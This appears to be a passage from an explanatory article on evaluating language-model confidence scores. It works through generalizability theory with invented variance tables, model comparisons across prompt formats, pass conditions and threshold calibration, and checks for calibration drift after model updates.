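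Riley and colleagues treat these rules as a starting point, because precision also depends on how the scores are spread. To show the danger of small samples, they simulated 100 studies of a perfectly calibrated model, each with 100 patients. Among patients with a predicted risk of 90%, the observed rate ranged from about 60% to 100% across studies.

Small samples also tend to raise the ECE, because chance gaps between confidence and accuracy add to it. In *The Confidence Trap* (2026), the average ECE rose from 0.240 in samples of 500 items to 0.263 in samples of 50, and its standard deviation rose from 0.008 to 0.038.

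### Crossing questions with formats

Changing one feature at a time can't show how much of the variation in confidence comes from the questions and how much from the format. Generalizability theory, a method from educational testing, estimates how much of the variance comes from each source. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, explains how to use it when language models grade students' writing, and the same method works for confidence. The numbers in the following example are invented.

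Suppose a model has answered four questions. A researcher shows it each answer again and asks how confident it is, once in each of two wordings. The answers and their correctness stay fixed while the wording changes.

| Question | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 97 | 83 | 90 |
| B | 81 | 79 | 80 |
| C | 71 | 69 | 70 |
| D | 67 | 53 | 60 |
| Average | 79 | 71 | 75 |

Each score is the sum of four parts:

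score = overall average + question effect + format effect + interaction

The format effect is the average drop in confidence from the first wording to the second, which is 8 points. The interaction is how much the drop on each question differs from that average. Confidence fell by 14 points on questions A and D but by only 2 on B and C, and only these differences between questions can change the ranking.

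To estimate the variances, the researcher first calculates a mean square for each source, which is its sum of squared deviations divided by its degrees of freedom. Here the mean squares are 333.3 for questions, 128 for wordings and 24 for the interaction. With four questions and two wordings,

interaction variance = 24

question variance = (333.3 − 24) / 2 ≈ 155

format variance = (128 − 24) / 4 = 26

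With one score in each cell, the interaction also includes any chance variation between runs.

A full study would add option rotations and response scales. Suppose it uses 200 multiple-choice questions, four rotations, three wordings and two scales, with all scores converted to percentages. That makes 24 formats and 4,800 scores. The table gives the variances in squared percentage points, and the example assumes that no other combination of features matters.

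| Source | Variance |
|---|---|
| Question | 100 |
| Rotation | 1 |
| Wording | 9 |
| Scale | 15 |
| Question × rotation | 12 |
| Question × wording | 24 |
| Question × scale | 24 |
| Remaining variation | 40 |

Two coefficients summarize how well the scores would hold up in other formats:

ranking coefficient = question variance / (question + interaction variance)

level coefficient = question variance / (question + interaction + format variance)

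The remaining variation counts as part of the interaction. For a single score per question, the ranking coefficient is 100 / (100 + 12 + 24 + 24 + 40), or 0.50, and the level coefficient is 100 / 225, or 0.44. When the researcher averages several scores, she divides each variance by the number of conditions the average covers. Over all 24 formats, the interaction variance falls to

12/4 + 24/3 + 24/2 + 40/24 ≈ 24.7

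and the format variance falls to 1/4 + 9/3 + 15/2, or 10.75. The table compares this with asking 24 times in one format, on the assumption that the remaining variation is all chance.

| Scores averaged for each question | Ranking coefficient | Level coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| One score | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 24 scores in one format | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| One score in each of 24 formats | 0.80 | 0.74 |

Repeating the same request reduces only chance variation, so a score can barely change between runs and still depend heavily on the format. Kishore found the same pattern in simulated grades. Five runs with one prompt and one model raised the ranking coefficient from 0.74 to 0.78, while four runs spread over two prompts and two models raised it to 0.88.

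The analysis has to keep the prompt features separate. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) crossed six versions of one prompt feature with six of another. Treating the 36 combinations as unrelated formats would have raised the coefficient from 0.257 to 0.629. Confidence intervals also can't treat the 4,800 scores as independent, because they come from only 200 questions. A researcher can resample whole questions with all 24 of their scores, much as *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) resamples students with all their answers. With only two scales and three wordings, the variance estimates are rough, and Kishore suggests using six to ten wordings.

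A high coefficient doesn't make a score valid. Kishore's simulated graders favoured long answers, and this bias increased the variance that the method counts as signal. Their grades still agreed well with human grades, and only a separate test for length revealed the bias. The score that reflected only difficulty in Xia and colleagues' simulation could also have a coefficient near 1. The researcher still has to measure AUROC and calibration in each format, and swap in wrong answers to see whether confidence falls.

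### When is a gap between two models too small to interpret?

In the example, the format variances add up to 25, so the standard deviation of the format effect is 5 points. Suppose model X has an average confidence of 86% and model Y has 82%, and that Y's scores depend on format as much as X's. If two teams tested the models in different, randomly chosen formats, the formats alone would produce a difference with a standard deviation of √(25 + 25), or about 7 points. A gap of up to 14 points, or two standard deviations, would not be unusual.

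Testing both models in the same format removes only the part of the format effect that they share. Suppose 9 of the 25 is specific to each model, with 1 from rotation, 3 from wording and 5 from scale. The last column shows 1.96 standard deviations, the range that would include 95% of the gaps caused by format.

| Comparison | Standard deviation of the gap | Gap that format could explain |
|---|---|---|
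| Different formats | √(25 + 25) = 7.1 | 14 points |
| Same single format | √(9 + 9) = 4.2 | 8 points |
| All 24 formats | √[2 × (1/4 + 3/3 + 5/2)] = 2.7 | 5 points |
| All 12 formats on one scale | √[2 × (1/4 + 3/3)] = 1.6 | 3 points |

The 4-point gap between X and Y is larger than the format effect only in the last row, which would support a claim about one scale but not about the models' confidence in general.

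Adding questions would reduce sampling error but not the format effect. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* compared models on a score read from their internal states, and the coefficient was 0.018. It would have risen to 0.021 with unlimited test items and to 0.541 with unlimited prompt formats.

### Pass conditions

The researcher should set the pass condition before collecting any scores. The conditions below are one reasonable set for the three uses of confidence.

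| Use | Pass condition |
|---|---|
| Ranking answers for checking | In every planned format, AUROC is reliably higher than that of a score based only on the type of question |
| Reading confidence as a probability | On new questions of the intended kind, accuracy is within a set margin of confidence near the decision threshold, and the Brier score beats a constant forecast |
| Comparing average confidence | On graded questions from several tasks, differences in confidence match differences in accuracy to within a set margin, and exceed what format could explain |

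If the ranked answers come from several formats, the order must also be consistent across those formats. The minimum could be Ghosh and colleagues' target of a rank correlation of at least 0.60 between every pair of formats.

A clinic that only wants to limit errors among the answers it sends out can calibrate the threshold instead of the scores, as *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) proposes. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) does this by splitting the graded answers in half, selecting candidate thresholds on one half and testing them on the other. A threshold passes if the upper 90% confidence limit on the error rate among answers scoring above it is below the permitted rate. Testing runs from the strictest threshold to the most permissive and stops at the first failure.

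If the permitted error rate is 5%, at least 45 graded answers must score above the threshold when none of them are wrong, because 0.95⁴⁵, the chance of 45 correct answers in a row at that error rate, is just under 0.10. If one answer is wrong, 77 are needed, and if two are wrong, 105 are needed. The guarantee applies only to questions like the graded ones, scored in the same way.

Comparing two models by their average confidence requires them to be equally overconfident. This condition is the hardest to meet, and showing that it holds may not be worth the effort, because an evaluator who has graded enough answers to do so already has a direct estimate of the models' accuracy on those tasks. Average confidence would save work only on later tasks, where she would have to assume that the models were still equally overconfident.

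### After a model update

A confidence threshold can stop working even if the model's accuracy hardly changes. In *Continual Calibration*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) trained five small open models on a series of new tasks and rechecked the earlier ones. Their method lists every answer option whose probability is above a threshold, which they had set so that about 90% of the lists would contain the correct answer. In the worst case, the share of Llama-3 8B's lists that contained the correct answer fell from 92% to 61%, while the model's accuracy stayed within three points of its starting value.

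Setting a new threshold for each task, using 200 graded examples and the updated model, usually brought the share back to within two points of the target. A single threshold for all tasks can meet the target on average while missing it on every task. In one series of tasks, the shortfall was 1.8 points with separate thresholds and 5.6 with a shared one.

Some of the study's more striking drops are less worrying than they look. In one smaller model, the share for a three-option task fell from 87% to 34% after training on an unrelated task, but the model's accuracy on it was only 30% before that training, no better than guessing.

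*RADE* (2026) recommends testing each update on a fixed set of requests and on a fresh set that differs from it. For the fixed set, it measures

drift = share of requests with a different outcome after the update

where the outcome might be answering, abstaining or passing the request to a person. A clinic could use this to find the patients' questions that a new version would stop sending to a doctor. The measure misses an answer that changes from right to wrong while the chatbot still sends it, so the clinic also has to grade the answers.

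### Missing experiments

No published study appears to have varied option order, request wording and response scale in combination on current leading models while keeping the answers fixed. Separate studies of each feature can't show whether a wording that is harmless on one scale causes problems on another. Kim and Kang's reporting checklist would make a combined study easier to repeat. If the study aimed to compare models, it would also need many of them. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) applied generalizability theory to the safety scores of five models, and its coefficient of 0.25 had a confidence interval from 0 to 0.88.

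Long tasks need their own tests. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that correctness and confidence are both harder to define when many different answers are valid. Errors are also harder to collect. If a coding agent fails one task in five, a researcher needs about 500 tasks to observe 100 failures. But the agent has to do each task only once, because the researcher can show it the finished work in all 24 formats.

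Researchers also need to test thresholds across updates to commercial models. Shihab and colleagues tested small models that they had changed by training on narrow tasks, so their results may not apply to a new release from OpenAI or Anthropic. A researcher could set a threshold on one release, apply it unchanged to the next, and record the error rate among the answers above it. Repeating this over several releases would show how often a clinic has to grade new answers and reset its threshold.
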